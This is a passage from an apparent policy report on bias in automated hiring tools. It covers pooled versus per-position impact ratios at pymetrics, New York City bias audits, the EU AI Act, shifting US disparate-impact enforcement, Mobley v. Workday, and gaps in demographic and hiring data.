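Separate figures for each position are therefore better evidence about the screening tool, but they don't show why 900 people from A and 100 from B applied for position 2. If position 2 was the better job and a recommender had shown it mainly to A, B was harmed before the tool scored anyone. Detecting that harm requires data on who saw each vacancy.

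### What pooling hid at pymetrics

Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling positions had hidden gaps in the recommendations that pymetrics makes from its assessment games. Across more than four million applications to 156 employers, the impact ratios for Black and Asian applicants were both about 0.9, above the four-fifths threshold. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 25.87% of applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact against their group.

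These figures are shares of applications, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, describes them as shares of applicants. The shares of applicants were higher: 30.7% of Black applicants and 18.5% of Asian applicants applied to at least one such position.

If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants at these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, it would have recommended 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications, or 29 in every 100. For Asian applicants, the figure was 25 in every 100. Only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against white applicants. Grouping the positions into broad occupations hid most of the adverse impact again. Only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

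The outcome in this study was the label "recommend" or "do not recommend", not an interview or a hire. The label depended on whether an applicant's score passed 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as close to a rejection because each position drew an average of 2,404 applications, too many for employers to review by hand. That is reasonable, but some employers may have considered applicants despite a "do not recommend" label, and others may have discriminated further among the people pymetrics recommended, so the gap in hires could be smaller or larger than the gap in labels.

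Adverse impact also doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The researchers couldn't tell whether the games measured anything the jobs required, or whether a fairer model would have worked just as well.

Even figures for each position count applications one at a time, while a job seeker needs only one employer to say yes. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. This was more than the researchers would expect if the decisions for each position were independent, and they attribute it to employers' reliance on one vendor. For comparison, they used an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, where rejection by every employer was about as common as they would expect if the companies decided independently.

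The comparison is less convincing because the experiment's designers made the fictitious applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even unrelated employers would all reject some of them. Firmer evidence that the choice of positions mattered comes from pymetrics, which ran 939 of the applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models.

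### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios for women and men, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

For a tool that sorts or selects people, the auditor calculates the share of people in each category who moved forward or received a particular classification. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share in each category who scored above the overall median. In both cases, the auditor then divides each category's share by the highest share for any category. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though this might lead to a lawsuit.

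The calculation doesn't normally include actual hires. The city's rules use being chosen for an interview as their example of selection, and when a tool produces scores, the auditor doesn't need to know what the employer did with them. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, take an assessment, and 520 from A and 480 from B score above the median. The published ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, 130 from A and 70 from B, the ratio for interviews is 0.54.

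The law may also permit the kind of pooling that hid the gaps at pymetrics. The city lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official sample calculation appears to merge all the data, and recommend auditing each position separately. They also cite research that found the law had limited effect, because employers have discretion over whether it applies to them.

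The law protects people who have applied for a specific job, so it doesn't cover most of the systems in this report, which recommend vacancies or help recruiters search for people who haven't applied.

### The EU's recruitment duties

The EU's AI Act covers more stages of hiring. It classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, including those that place targeted job ads, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Recommending vacancies to job seekers is much like showing them targeted ads, although the Act's list of examples doesn't explicitly include recommenders.

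Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, document how the system works and allow human oversight. Employers will have to monitor the systems they use and inform candidates about them. The Act doesn't prescribe an impact ratio or require anyone to count hires by group, so a developer could examine its click data carefully and still learn little about who gets hired.

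These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Until then, complaints depend mainly on existing equality and data-protection law. The Dutch and French equality bodies have already applied equality law to job ads, using evidence about who saw the ads.

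### American enforcement since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and other federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the government on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines, including the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII". The Uniform Guidelines contain the four-fifths guideline.

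According to the Justice Department's summary, the objection is that the guidelines could make employers liable for unequal results whatever their likely intent, which pressured them to discriminate by race to even out the numbers. The concern is plausible, since hiring by quota is the quickest way to fix a ratio. But an employer can defend a practice that produces unequal results as necessary for the job, so the ratio alone doesn't decide a case.

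The opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end disparate-impact claims by private individuals or under state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. The National Law Review article reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that the rescission wouldn't affect how other agencies use the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the proposal to the White House for review.

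Rescission would also remove the EEOC's written policy of usually not acting against employers whose overall results are balanced. Teal would still apply, so an employer could lose a private lawsuit over one step of its process. The main practical change is that rejected applicants must increasingly bring cases themselves, with less money and less power to investigate than a federal agency.

### Mobley v. Workday and state law

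The best-known private case is against Workday, whose software many employers use to process applications. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that he was discriminated against as a Black, disabled man over 40 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

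Workday doesn't employ these applicants, so the court first had to decide whether they could sue it. In 2024, the judge rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the claim that it had acted as its customers' agent. In 2025, the judge provisionally let the age claims proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 and over. In June 2026, the court refused to dismiss claims against the company, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). That ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

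The alleged harm occurred at the screening stage, so if Teal's reasoning applies, Workday couldn't defend the software merely by showing that its customers eventually hired a balanced workforce. But the plaintiffs' evidence from many employers will combine very different jobs, and pooling the figures could hide a real gap or create a false one.

Workday also argued that California's civil rights law didn't apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that a judge called the argument "odd" and said it could expose the California-based company to the laws of all 50 states.

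California's regulations on automated hiring took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's discrimination law to systems that screen résumés or direct job ads to particular groups, and require employers to keep related records for four years. Whether an employer tested for bias can count for or against it. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI, including in hiring, but in 2025 it postponed the law's start. Neither state made equal hire rates a sufficient defence.

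### The legal risk of different weights for different groups

If a platform closes a gap by treating groups differently, this can be disparate treatment. In the two-job example used to explain LinkedIn's framework, the best result came from ranking jobs with different weights for each group. If those groups were men and women, the platform would be using sex to decide which vacancies a person saw.

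Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence, because Title VII protects men as well as women and white applicants as well as Black ones. The 1991 amendments also prohibit adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. Whether a recommender's score counts as an employment test is debatable, but a platform that set weights by group would risk having to argue the question in court.

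In 2009, the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because of the racial pattern in who passed. The Court held that an employer can't do this to avoid disparate-impact liability unless it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable. In 1999, a federal appeals court was more accepting of Nassau County, New York, which had redesigned its police entrance exam to reduce the exam's adverse impact. Unlike New Haven, which threw out its results, Nassau County changed the exam's design and scored every candidate the same way.

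These cases suggest that a platform faces less legal risk if it compares how several sets of weights affect men and women, then uses one set for everybody. But using one set can reduce fairness. In the two-job example, any single set of weights shows everyone the same job, so one group always gets its second choice. Separate weights for each person, learned without using sex, could avoid this.

Some of the systems described earlier are more exposed to discrimination claims. LinkedIn used inferred gender to re-rank candidates for recruiters, and the exploration model tested at a Fortune 500 company used race as an input. Although both increased the representation of a group that had been at a disadvantage, a candidate whom either system moved down might still argue that it had treated them differently because of sex or race.

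### Missing records on groups and hires

A company can leave race and sex out of its ranking model and still need data on them to test the results. Employers decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data, and about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. The researchers had too little data to test for adverse impact against Black applicants in more than half of the 1,746 positions. They expect their results to understate the adverse impact.

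Missing data can also distort a ratio. Suppose 80 of 100 white applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants pass a screen, a ratio of 0.75. If half of the Black applicants who fail had left the question about race blank, the auditor would see 60 passes out of 80, and the ratio would rise to 0.94. The outside audit of LinkedIn found that guessing race from names is a poor substitute for self-reported data. In Europe, data-protection law restricts the collection of ethnicity, although the AI Act allows developers to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

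American regulators are about to have less information too. Companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the race and sex of their workforce every year. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending these reports, and in December it voted 2–1 to do so (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). For six decades, the reports had helped the agency look for signs of discrimination. They counted employees, not applicants, so they couldn't be used to calculate a hire rate, but they could show that a company employed far fewer women than its competitors.

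Data on hiring are split among companies. The platform records who saw and clicked on a vacancy, the screening company records whom it recommended, and the employer records who started work. LinkedIn tries to make up for the missing data with confirmed hires, which depend on members updating their profiles. Following applicants from the first screen to the job would require these companies to link their records, and each has a legal reason to hesitate because the linked records could become evidence against it.

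Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access, as the EU does for very large online platforms. They obtained the pymetrics data through a voluntary agreement and acknowledge that their findings may discourage other companies from making similar agreements.
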